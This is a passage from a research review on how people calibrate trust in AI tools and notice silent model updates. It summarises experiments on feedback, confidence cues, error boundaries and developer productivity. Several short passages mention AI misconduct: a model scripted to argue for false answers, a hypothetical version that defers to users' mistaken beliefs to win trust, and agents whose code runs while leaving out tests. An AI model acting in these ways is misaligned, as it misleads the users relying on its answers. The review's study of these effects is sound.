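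These results suggest that Ruth is more likely to see changes that haven't happened than to miss small ones that have, because people are most prone to overreact when changes are rare and the evidence is weak. If a tool gets a new model every 77 days and she checks two answers a day, there is one change in 154 checked answers, or a chance of about 0.6% per answer. This is well below the lowest rate that Massey and Wu tested, although silent updates would raise it. Each answer is also weak evidence. If reliability has fallen from 95% to 90%, a checked answer shifts the odds, on average, about a quarter as much as a ball from the 60:40 urns did.

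A replication, *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* (Wang, Wu and Wu, 2026), tested a rate of change close to Ruth's. Its 30 participants treated a 1% chance of a switch as if it were 3.7%, and a 10% chance as if it were 6.5%. They also underreacted to strong evidence. Seeing a blue ball should have multiplied their estimated odds of a switch by nine, but it multiplied them by only 3.5. Someone who reacted to an AI tool the same way might suspect an update after two unlucky errors, yet be too slow to accept that a tool had become much worse.

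Practice helps only a little. In *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2025), 240 students each played 20 rounds with the same urns and the same chance of a switch, and after every round they were shown when the switch had happened. Their system neglect shrank only modestly, and they learned mostly where the balls were highly informative. In some of the other conditions, the response that would have earned the most in one round did badly in the next, so students learned little from the feedback. Ruth doesn't get this feedback at all after a silent update.

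Other experiments are more encouraging. In *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (2007), Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues had 18 people choose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle, and told them after each choice which colour was correct. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, the odds switched between 80% blue and 80% green every 30 or 40 trials. Participants used a higher learning rate in the volatile phase, and their average rate in both phases was close to that of an ideal learner, although nobody had told them how often the odds would change.

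People can keep two learning rates at once. In *Learning environment-specific learning rates*, participants learned faster in a volatile environment than in a stable one, while the task switched between the two at random. A person who uses one tool that changes often and another that stays fixed might therefore learn to weigh the two tools' errors differently.

But the changes that Behrens and colleagues used were very large. An AI tool that went from 80% right to 20% right would be just as easy to notice. Smaller changes are harder to tell from chance. Pulcu and Browning (2025) tested this directly in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* by varying real change and random noise independently. Their 70 participants learned faster when the underlying values changed more, as they should have. But they did not consistently learn more slowly when the results were noisier,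 and when real change was low, extra noise made them learn faster. A computer model with only rough estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty behaved much the same way, and Pulcu and Browning conclude that people mistake some noise for change. For Ruth, noise would be a chance cluster of errors from an unchanged tool. None of these experiments used an AI tool, and participants saw a result every time, so the findings show how people learn when evidence is plentiful.

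### When a few answers are enough

Large drops in reliability can be detected quickly. If the assistant's reliability fell from 95% to 50%, Ruth would have an 83% chance of finding at least four errors in her next ten checks. An unchanged tool would produce that many only about once in a thousand sets of ten. She could therefore detect a drop this large within five working days, without using any statistics.

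Ruth can also save time by checking only the kind of question she thinks an update has affected. Suppose one question in five is about dates, and an update lowers reliability on dates from 95% to 70% but leaves everything else at 95%. Overall reliability falls to 90%, which takes about 430 randomly checked answers per version to detect. If Ruth checks only dates, she needs about 30 per version. At two checks a day, that takes 16 days instead of 216. She saves this time only if she guesses correctly which questions the update has affected.

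Some answers also give users more information than just whether they are right. In *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities*, Foucault and Meyniel (2024) had 96 people track two hidden quantities that changed without notice. In one task, people estimated the position of an unseen person from where his snowballs landed. When he moved, they corrected their estimate almost completely after one snowball. In the other task, they estimated the share of blue on a hidden wheel from the colours it produced, and they were still learning faster than usual at the eighth colour after a change. Both patterns were close to ideal, because one snowball gives much more information about a position than one colour does about a proportion.

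An unfamiliar kind of error can reveal an update faster than counting errors does. If the old version of an assistant gave payroll figures in the wrong currency once in 1,000 answers and the new one does so once in 20, a single case multiplies the odds of a switch by 50. In the earlier example, that would raise the probability from 5% to 77%. A sudden change in tone or layout could reveal an update just as quickly, although it might have nothing to do with reliability.

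Users do form opinions of new models this fast. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported on 24 November 2026, while GPT-6.2 was still rolling out, that fans of the older model already considered the new one inferior. Few of them could have checked enough answers to detect a 5-point difference in reliability. They may have noticed a large decline on tasks they knew well, or just disliked how the new model wrote.

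## Experiments in which users are told after each case whether the AI was right

Ruth checks two answers a day and never learns whether most of the others were right. In several experiments, researchers instead told participants after every case whether the AI had been correct. These conditions are close to ideal for learning how far to trust a tool, so anything people fail to learn in them will probably be harder to learn in ordinary use.

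### Learning to read an AI's confidence

Some AI tools report a confidence level with their answers, but it is often too high. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for this. Each of the 200 participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's answer to which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer, to the nearest 10%. The participant judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately. The colours always had equal numbers of dots, so only the AI's confidence level could help participants judge its answer.

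Participants did this 50 times. The simulated AI was right half the time in all four versions of the experiment, but the versions differed in how its confidence related to whether it was right.

| Version | AI's typical confidence when right | AI's typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Participants' accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
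| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Participants would have scored 50% by guessing. In the overconfident version, they at first judged 62% of the AI's wrong answers to be right. By the last ten trials, they misjudged only 19% of its wrong answers and still recognised 92% of its right ones. The expected calibration error fell in all four versions, so calibration improved as well as discrimination.

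The reversed version was much harder because participants had to learn that a confident answer was probably wrong. Li and Steyvers counted anyone who scored 60% or less over the last 20 trials as a non-learner. In the reversed version, 44% of participants were non-learners, compared with fewer than 15% in the others.

To explain how people learned, Li and Steyvers built a model with two quantities for each person. Baseline trust, b, is her general tendency to trust the AI, whatever confidence it reports. Sensitivity, w, is how strongly her trust rises with the reported confidence. The model uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes about 2.2 and 10% becomes about −2.2. If the AI reports confidence c, the person's trust v in that answer follows from:

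log-odds(v) = b + w × log-odds(c)

Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the AI's stated confidence at face value. Participants started with an average b of about 0.6, so when the AI's stated confidence in an answer was 50%, they put the chance that it was right at about 65%.

The feedback then produces a prediction error, which is 1 − v if the AI was right and −v if it was wrong. The model adjusts both quantities in proportion to this error:

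- new b = old b + learning rate for b × prediction error
- new w = old w + learning rate for w × prediction error × log-odds(c)

The learning rates differ for right and wrong answers. For example, a participant in the overconfident version might start with b at 0.62 and w at 0.6. When the AI reports 90% confidence, her trust is 87%, but the answer is wrong, so the prediction error is −0.87. For wrong answers in this version, Li and Steyvers estimated learning rates of 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w. Her b drops to 0.22 and her w to 0.50, and the next time the AI reports 90% confidence, her trust is 79%. After 50 trials, the average b in this version was −1.9. Trust in an answer with 50% confidence was then only 13%, which was appropriate because nearly all such answers were wrong.

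In the reversed version, w had to become negative. It reached −2.15 on average among the people who learned the pattern, but ended at 0.01 among the non-learners, who had stopped treating confidence as a good sign but had not begun to treat it as a bad one. The model matched participants' judgements on 75% of trials, leaving a good deal of individual behaviour unexplained.

Several features made this task easier than judging a real tool. The cue never changed, and someone who used it perfectly would have been right 97% of the time. That corresponds to an AUC above 0.99, well above that of real language models' internal confidence signals. Participants also had nothing else to attend to, whereas Ruth has to work out which features of an answer matter.

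It also helped that the AI was wrong half the time, because 50 trials then contained about 25 errors to learn from. A tool that is right 95% of the time makes about 25 errors in 500 answers. Ruth would need 250 days to check 500 answers, longer than GPT-5.6 Sol was due to stay in ordinary chats. She would also have less reason to check them, because she would already be right 95% of the time if she accepted every answer.

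### Learning where an AI goes wrong

Ruth's main cue is the type of question, which she learned by noticing what the assistant's errors had in common. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studies how people learn such patterns. It defines an AI's "error boundary" as the line between the cases the AI gets right and those it gets wrong.

Their participants worked on an imaginary assembly line, where a simulated AI called Marvin advised them whether each object was defective. Accepting Marvin's advice earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Participants could instead press a button to compute the correct answer, which earned nothing, so accepting was worthwhile only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. They had no way to judge the objects on their own, so they could make money only by learning which ones Marvin got wrong.

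Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker first learned to reject its advice on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She learned to reject its advice on those too, but later accepted it on another small red circle. After about 45 rounds she worked out that colour was irrelevant, and from then on she made the best choice every time.

Bansal and colleagues varied three things, including the simplicity of Marvin's error boundary and the number of visible features. Workers earned more when Marvin's errors followed one rule, such as "red and square", than when they followed two, such as "red and square, or small and circular". Workers generally earned less when objects had more visible features, since there were more possible patterns to consider.

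Randomness in Marvin's errors hindered workers the most. In the simplest version, Marvin was wrong about every object that fitted the pattern and no others. When it was wrong about only 85% or 70% of those objects, workers found the pattern harder to learn, but their choices still improved over time. When it was wrong about 85% of those objects and 15% of the rest, workers barely improved, and only about half of them made the best choice.

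The payoffs may account for part of that last result. If Marvin is wrong about 15% of the objects outside the pattern, accepting its advice on them earns an average of only 1 cent, compared with 4 cents in the simplest version. Workers therefore lost little by rejecting good advice. The experiment was also small, with 25 workers in each condition, and Bansal and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. That probably excluded some workers who tried but failed to learn, so the results may make learning look easier than it was.

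Ruth's assistant also makes errors on both sides of the boundary, getting 30% of dates and 3% of general rules wrong. That is a difference of 27 percentage points, compared with 70 for Marvin even in the hardest version. But Ruth has an advantage over Marvin's workers, whose pattern was arbitrary. She can think of reasons why an assistant might have trouble with dates, so she has a sensible guess to test.

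Users of language models may also be unable to see the feature that predicts errors. Bansal and colleagues note that errors look random to a person if they depend on differences she can't perceive. In a theoretical paper, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) points out that small changes in wording, length or formatting can turn a right answer into a wrong one. He concludes that a model with high average accuracy can still be hard to use well if its reliability varies and users can't tell where it is unreliable.

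### Why reported trust often stays the same

In both of these experiments, researchers used people's choices to infer what they had learned. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) instead asked people after every case to estimate the chance that the AI would be right next time. Their 240 participants did ten cases of each of three tasks with a simulated assistant, which was scripted to be right 30% of the time when finding grammar errors, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. In each case, participants either let the AI answer or answered themselves, and then saw the correct answer before giving their estimate.

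The team compared these estimates with the Beta-Bernoulli formula from the previous section. To find how much weight each person gave her starting belief, they asked how much she would trust the AI if its next answer were right, and how much if it were wrong. Someone who trusts the AI at 70%, and would move to about 73% after a right answer or 64% after a wrong one, treats her starting belief as worth ten checked answers.

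On average, participants changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as the formula required. The slope relating their actual changes to the ideal ones was 0.494, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would be no response. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a reanalysis by the same team, reports that 67.3% of the estimates did not change at all after feedback. Those that did change moved about as far as they should have, with a slope of 0.949. The average of 0.494 combines these two groups.

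The higher figure comes only from the occasions when people reacted, and they were more likely to react when the result surprised them. It therefore does not show that people learn almost perfectly when they pay attention.

A user may learn from a case and still report the same estimate. One more right answer may raise even an ideal learner's estimate by only half a point, and a person who thinks in steps of five or ten would report the same figure again. She might also be tired of moving a slider after every case. Researchers cannot tell from the data whether one of these things happened or she really failed to learn.

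Rounding probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because small changes should eventually add up to one large enough to report. Some participants never changed their estimate during any task, so they ended as far from the AI's actual accuracy as they started, an average of 29.5 percentage points. Participants who changed their estimate at least once went from an average of 30.5 points off to 21.1. An ideal learner who started 30.5 points off and gave that initial belief as much weight as ten observed answers would have ended about 15 points off. So even the participants who changed their estimates were still poorly calibrated after ten cases with full feedback.

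Participants who reported more trust in the AI were more likely to let it answer, so the estimates did reflect real differences in trust. Among participants with the same trust in the AI, those who were more confident in their own ability relied on it less, so reliance alone would have been a poor measure of trust here.

### Generalising from one task to another

A user can't check a tool on every type of question, so she has to guess how it will do on new types from those she has seen. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people who finished one task with 10 points more trust began the next with about 3 points more. Some carry-over is reasonable when the same system does both tasks, because a tool that is good at one may well be good at the other. Here it misled people, because the AI's accuracy was scripted separately for each task. An earlier experiment, *Capturing Humans' Mental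 Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), also found that people expected an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied these guesses on a much larger scale. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimates. The team collected 18,972 of these judgements about questions from 79 tasks. For most pairs of questions picked at random, seeing one answer did not change people's expectations about the other.

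When people did generalise, they did so consistently enough for a small language model trained on their judgements to predict many of the changes in their expectations. It predicted that a wrong answer about chemistry makes people doubt the AI's answer about metabolism, but that a right answer about a television sitcom does not affect their trust in its arithmetic. Wrong answers also change expectations more often than right ones do.

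Such inferences would be sensible about a person but can be wrong about a language model. For example, people became more confident that Llama-2 70B could do arithmetic after it correctly answered an economics question that required a calculation, but it then got a basic arithmetic question wrong.

An update can add to a model's abilities without removing any and still give its users worse results. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and a second that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Someone who sees that the first model can do only arithmetic will use it for nothing else and get only right answers. If an update replaces it with the second model, she may see it solve a multivariable problem and trust it with all three kinds of problem. If she asks equal numbers of each, a third of the answers she relies on will be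 wrong.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether real models mislead people in this way by scoring eight of them on how well people's predicted trust matched the correctness of the models' answers. GPT-4 scored best when trusting a wrong answer counted the same as doubting a right one, but worst when trusting a wrong answer counted 99 times as much. They concluded that larger models can give people false confidence.

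However, the differences at that setting were tiny. GPT-4 scored 0.379, and the highest-scoring model, the much smaller Alpaca, scored 0.392. The score at that setting depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model's wrong answers, and not on how many wrong answers it gives. The result therefore suggests that people were no better at spotting GPT-4's errors than those of weaker models, but not that using GPT-4 would do them more harm. All eight models are old, so the ranking is of little use today.

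Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, suggest that people make these mistaken guesses because they assume that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly, and it did no better on the problems people found easy than on those they found hard. But participants expected it to do worse on the hard ones. They also lost more trust in it when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

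In one experiment, 117 participants made 60 choices about whether a human or the AI should solve a problem, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Half the problems were easy for humans, who got 78% of them right, and half were hard, with humans getting 23% right. The AI got 66% right on both halves, so the best policy was to use it only for hard problems. Some participants did not learn this policy despite the feedback. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 55% of participants settled on the best policy and 34% chose the AI for everything. When the researchers presented it as a plain "black box", 73% settled on the best policy and 15% chose the AI for everything.

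Participants made some of these mistakes because they had too little evidence. By the formula in the previous section, telling 66% from 78% takes about 215 results for each option, and participants made only 30 choices about easy problems. But both groups had the same number of choices, so the gap between them probably comes from what they expected of the AI. If a chatbot seems human, users may judge it as they would a person, and so expect one that beats humans at hard problems to beat them at easy ones too.

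Strange mistakes can also put people off a good tool. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless answers from a usually accurate parenting chatbot. Some saw errors that a person might have made, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the question was which brand to buy. Others saw answers that were no less useful but made less sense, such as a recommendation for baby food. Afterwards, 49% of the first group chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of the second.

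Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 people watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a prize of 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. They were 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 after failures on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance. However, failures on simple diagrams did lower people's ratings of how useful AI would be to them. In a further analysis, people who rarely read or watch anything about AI bid less after five failures on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones. People who follow the subject may already expect AI to fail at easy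 tasks.

Four extra failures in ten attempts also lowered bids by only 6 cents, although average winnings would fall by 20 cents if the tool's success rate stayed at what participants had seen. Some of that caution was reasonable, because ten attempts are weak evidence and success also depended on how well participants wrote their instructions.

These experiments show what people can learn when they get feedback on every answer. Most users don't, so the successes are best read as an upper limit on what users learn in practice. The failures are probably more informative about ordinary use, since a pattern that people miss with full feedback will be harder to find without it. People might overcome some of these failures with longer practice. A busy programmer may see as many results in a day as Li and Steyvers's participants saw in the whole experiment, and she can continue the next day.

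## Studies of users who seldom learn of the AI's errors

Outcome feedback can fail Ruth in four ways, and she might meet all of them in the same month.

| Outcome feedback | Example | What Ruth may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | She explains a rule to a supplier in the assistant's words, and nobody ever looks into it | That silence means the answer was right |
| Delayed | The tax office corrects a filing from last year | That the present version makes the same mistake |
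| Selective | She looks up only the answers she doubts | That the assistant is worse than it is |
| Misleading | The assistant gives the same threshold she remembers, but both are out of date | That the assistant got it right |

Most of the relevant experiments leave feedback out altogether.

### Advice that nobody confirms or corrects

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues gave some people feedback on an AI's advice and gave others none. In their third experiment, 420 psychology students first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. Some of them then discussed five of these questions with GPT-4.5, a now outdated OpenAI model. In the first four conversations, the researchers instructed the model to argue for the right answer every time with some students and for the wrong answer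 every time with others. In the fifth, it always argued for the wrong answer to a question that the student had answered correctly with high confidence (95% on average).

| Share of students who switched to the wrong answer in the fifth conversation | Model right four times | Model wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Students who got no feedback | 38% | 48% |

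After four conversations with feedback, most students discounted a model that was always wrong, but students without feedback showed no sign of learning to do so. The difference between 38% and 48% is the opposite of what learning would produce and could be due to chance.

Feedback also had a downside. After students had seen the model proved right four times, two-thirds of them gave up a correct answer when the model contradicted it. Only 38% did so when nobody had confirmed the model's record. Ruth would be in a similar position if a tool with a good, well-checked record became worse overnight.

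Two earlier experiments by the same team ended with a question on which the student was unsure. Among the 128 students who received no feedback, 90% followed the model after it had given four right answers and 89% after four wrong ones. Among the 123 who received feedback, 95% followed it after four right answers, and 61% still did after four confirmed errors in a row.

The students without feedback noticed some errors. When they disagreed with the model in their first conversation, it persuaded 88% of them if it was arguing for the truth and 54% if it was not. Afterwards, students who had talked to the always-wrong model gave it a somewhat higher rating for how often it was wrong (4.0 on a seven-point scale, against 3.0 among students who had talked to the always-right model). They also reported slightly less trust in the model, but they relied on it just as much.

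Few real assistants are instructed to argue for falsehoods, and four conversations give users little time to learn. But an adviser that is always wrong should be much easier to catch than one that is wrong one time in ten. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) had people judge from images whether someone was over 21. It also gave no feedback on the AI's recommendations, and it found no learning over time on average.

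### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

Users who never learn whether a model was right may judge it by how often it agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021) tested this in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*. Participants read the profiles of two real speed daters and predicted whether one would want to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their own. The researchers scripted the model's predictions.

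In the first experiment, 301 people made 20 predictions of a kind people tend to feel confident about, then ten of a kind they feel unsure about. They never learned the outcomes. The model's three versions were each right on 70% of the first 20 cases, but they agreed with the majority opinion on 40%, 70% and 100% of those cases, respectively.

The three versions made identical predictions on the final ten cases, but people who had used the high-agreement version switched to its answer more often than people who had used the low-agreement version, by about half a standard deviation. They also followed it more when it was wrong and believed it was more accurate.

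Most people were confidently wrong about six of the first 20 cases. The high-agreement version made the same six mistakes, so it could not correct anyone. The low-agreement version got those six right and made its own six mistakes on cases where most people were right. It would have been more useful, but people relied on it least. The high-agreement version also gave misleading feedback, because each shared mistake looked like a correct answer.

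A little arithmetic shows when agreement is a good guide. Suppose that Ruth is right a share h of the time when she feels confident, and that the tool's reliability on the same questions is r. If each question has two possible answers and her errors are unrelated to the tool's, the share of questions on which they agree is:

h × r + (1 − h) × (1 − r)

| Ruth right when confident | Tool right | Errors | Agreement |
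|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | Unrelated | 86% |
| 95% | 70% | Unrelated | 68% |
| 70% | 90% | Unrelated | 66% |
| 70% | 70% | The same ones | 100% |

If Ruth knows her subject, the rate at which she agrees with the tool is within a few points of its true reliability. She underrates a good tool by 24 points if she is overconfident, and overrates a poor one by 30 points if it shares her mistakes.

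Suppose the government has raised a payroll threshold and Ruth hasn't heard. When a new version of the assistant gives the new figure, she is sure the old one is right, so she mistakes the improvement for a fault. A version that deferred more readily to what users already think would gain trust without being right more often.

In their second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 people, after the first 20 cases, that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. People who were told 80% relied on the model more, and how often it had agreed with them no longer clearly affected their reliance. This protected them from relying too much on a model that shared their mistakes. But a score from 20 cases is weak evidence, since 16 right out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 58% to 92%.

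A third experiment, with 402 people and again no feedback, varied how confident participants were in the cases where they agreed or disagreed with the model. Disagreeing with the model on a case they felt sure about lowered reliance among participants who had mostly agreed with it on other such cases. It made no clear difference to those who had mostly agreed with it on cases where they were guessing. Lu and Yin infer that people who feel unsure about most cases may not be concerned enough when a model contradicts one of the few things they do know. Lu and Yin had to exclude almost a quarter of the participants to make the groups comparable, so this result is less secure than the first experiment's.

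People seem to treat human advisers in much the same way. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), Pescetelli and Yeung found that participants rated accurate advisers as more trustworthy than inaccurate ones, with or without feedback. Accurate advisers also influenced decisions more, but without feedback this difference was not statistically significant.

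Agreement may also explain why the students without feedback in the GPT-4.5 experiments learned so little. Jones and colleagues had the always-right and the always-wrong model each agree with every student on exactly two of the first four questions, so students could not use agreement to tell the models apart. Ruth is usually right about payroll, so she would probably have disagreed with the always-wrong model most of the time. The result applies best to people who ask about things they don't know.

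### Judging an answer by its explanation

Someone with no opinion of her own about a question can judge an AI's answer by little except its text. Steyvers and colleagues put 301 people in this position. Each saw 40 exam or trivia questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The estimates of those who read the models' ordinary explanations distinguished right answers from wrong ones far less well than the models' internal confidence did.

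On the exam questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right. For GPT-3.5, the expected calibration error was about 29 points, whether or not people considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic. Part of this gap arose because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the model had low confidence, and it got only 55% of them right. Someone with an accurate view of the model's usual performance would still have trusted it too much on these questions.

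In the second part of the study, 179 of the participants saw explanations that varied in how sure the model said it was (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and in length (long, short or without reasons). For GPT-3.5, the typical lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. Participants sensibly trusted "I am not sure" much less than "I am sure". But they also trusted longer explanations more, even though their AUC was no better with long explanations (0.54) than with those without reasons (0.57).

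Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence narrowed both gaps. The researchers kept only the judgements where the wording happened to match that confidence, for example where an answer with a low probability came with the words "I am not sure". In this subset, people's trust was closer to the models' accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The result is a simulation from existing data, since no one used a tool that worked this way throughout, and the models are old.

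Judging the model's answers better did not help participants answer more accurately. On the exam questions, they kept the model's choice 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's choice would have been right 39% of the time. They could sometimes sense that an answer was doubtful but had no better one to replace it. Ruth can look up a threshold or ring the accountant, so noticing a doubtful answer is more useful to her.

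### Late and partial feedback

Delayed feedback makes it harder to work out what went wrong. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had people play six short naval battle games with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. Each minute, the advisers recommended how many aircraft to send, and the player decided. Players could see the score, but it combined the effects of both advisers' recommendations and of several earlier decisions. The 26 players in the analysis changed their strategy more after bad games than after good ones. They often failed to identify the decisions that had caused a defeat, and they tended to blame one of the two advisers in a way that had little relation to the real cause.

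Every player faced the same delay, so the study cannot show how much of the confusion the delay caused. To find out, researchers would have to give two groups the same AI and the same verdicts, with one group getting the verdicts immediately and the other weeks later. There seems to be no well-known experiment of this kind with an AI tool, although a lesser-known one may exist. Late verdicts are clearly hard to learn from in practice. When a letter arrives about last year's filing, Ruth has to remember whether the wrong figure came from the assistant, her own typing or the accountant's changes, and then which version of the assistant she was using.

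Research on selective feedback has a similar gap. The theory predicts that people who check only suspicious answers will underrate a tool. A direct test would have to let users choose which of an AI's outputs to check and show them only those results. The nearest experiment is *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), in which some participants gave corrective feedback to an AI system and others did not. Those who gave feedback believed the system was less accurate, whether or not its accuracy had changed. Correcting errors may make them more memorable, but the study did not test selective checking. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* presents a computer model in which a person's choices about when to rely on a system affect the evidence she later collects about it. The model's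 prediction has not yet been tested on people.

### What developers believed about their own speed

A randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, is the best-known test of whether people who use AI at work all day judge it better than students in a short experiment. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large public software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each. A random draw decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, most of them used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

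Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer with AI.

The developers misjudged how much the AI helped them, but this doesn't show how well they judged whether its suggestions were correct. A developer could know which suggestions were wrong and still underestimate the time she spent reading and repairing them. The developers were hardly credulous, since they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They were also fairly good at predicting which tasks would take long. But they had no comparison, because nobody does the same task both with and without AI. They got plenty of feedback on the code as they worked, but almost none on how long it would have taken them without AI.

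The slowdown itself is probably out of date. The first trial had only 16 developers, and its plausible range was wide, from 2% to 39% slower. METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial were an estimated 18% faster with AI, and the 47 newcomers 4% faster, but both ranges included no effect.

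METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they wanted to use AI for. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some developers found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more now than it did in early 2025, but cannot say by how much.

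Developers' beliefs may therefore have become more accurate simply because the tools improved, without the developers having learned to judge them. For example, a developer who always says that AI makes them 20% faster will be right once it does.

In a separate survey of 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven people reported gains in value of at least tenfold on more than one question. Two of them had public work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample was far from random, since only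 about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own 2025 trial was the only study it knew of that had compared believed and measured gains among the same people.

### What is known about how often people check

Figures on trust in AI are easier to find than figures on how often users check its output. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of developers, as Dubach summarises it, 46% did not trust AI output, and 66% named answers that are "almost right but not quite" as their main frustration. Neither figure measures how many answers the developers checked, and they could be frustrated only by the near misses they had caught.

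The screen recordings from METR's 2025 trial provide more direct evidence. Becker and colleagues labelled the developers' activity in steps of about ten seconds and found that, when developers could use AI, they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Most of them also reported making major changes to the AI's code. These were specialists working on projects with strict standards, where another developer usually reviews each change, so ordinary users may well check less. Time spent is also only a rough guide to how well people check, because one careful look at a risky change may be worth more than a glance at every line. METR asked people how they review AI output in its 2026 survey, but left their answers out of the published analysis.

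A deeper problem with self-reports is that people can't report errors they haven't noticed. Ruth could sincerely tell a survey that she checks every important answer and still miss most of the errors, because she decides which answers are important partly by how doubtful they look. Surveys that ask people whether their trust is well placed have the same problem, since people who have never heard about the AI's mistakes have no reason to rate themselves poorly. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* asked users to judge their own calibration because it had no independent evidence of how well the system performed.

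A useful record would cover a random sample of outputs, including those nobody questioned, and show whether the user checked each one and whether it was right. Researchers could then work out what share of the errors users catch, which they cannot learn from surveys or time logs.

### When the code fails to run

These findings concern people who seldom learn of the AI's errors, whereas programmers often see bad code crash within seconds. A programmer who sees dozens of results a day should soon become good at predicting which requests will produce code that runs, though that is only part of knowing what her tool can do.

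A programmer learns much less about code that runs but is still wrong. Becker and colleagues report early evidence that AI agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often build a task's core function, but typically left out important documentation and key tests, or broke the project's style rules. Someone who only ran the code would have counted these as successes. The missing tests are a particular problem because they would have exposed later mistakes. Newer agents may leave out less, but a programmer can't learn that just by running the code.

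An update can therefore make a tool seem to have improved much more than it has. Suppose a programmer asks two versions of a tool for 100 pieces of code each.

| Version | Crash at once | Run with a hidden fault | Run correctly | Share of running code with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 7 | 3 | 90 | 3.2% |
| New | 3 | 6 | 91 | 6.2% |

The new version is slightly more reliable overall, at 91% instead of 90%, but code that runs is now almost twice as likely to contain a fault. The programmer sees crashes fall by more than half, so she might naturally review the rest less closely.

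## Experiments in which the AI is changed during use

The programmer who reviews less because she sees fewer crashes is judging a new version by what she learned from the old one. Researchers have recreated this problem by changing an AI while people were using it. Some told participants about the change and others did not. Some of the changes improved the AI, some made it worse, and some did both.

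### A better AI and worse results

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that an update can make an AI more accurate and still leave its user worse off. They reused the imaginary assembly line from their work on error boundaries, along with its simulated AI, Marvin, and its payoffs. Participants gained 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice.

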